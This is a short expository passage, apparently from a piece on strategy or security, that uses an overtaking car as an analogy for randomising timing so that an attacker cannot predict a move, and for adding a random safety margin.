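The overtaking car's random phases do badly on the first test. An honest driver in A's place might brake to let B in just as B brakes too. An attacker could also use any signal that helped the honest driver predict B's next move.

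B could avoid the conflict by making its random choice before it pulls out. For each manoeuvre, it could add a new random margin of up to five seconds to the clear road it needs. An attacker could not be sure when B would start to overtake, and the margin would give B more time to get back into its lane. Other drivers would only see B stay behind the vehicle ahead a little longer.
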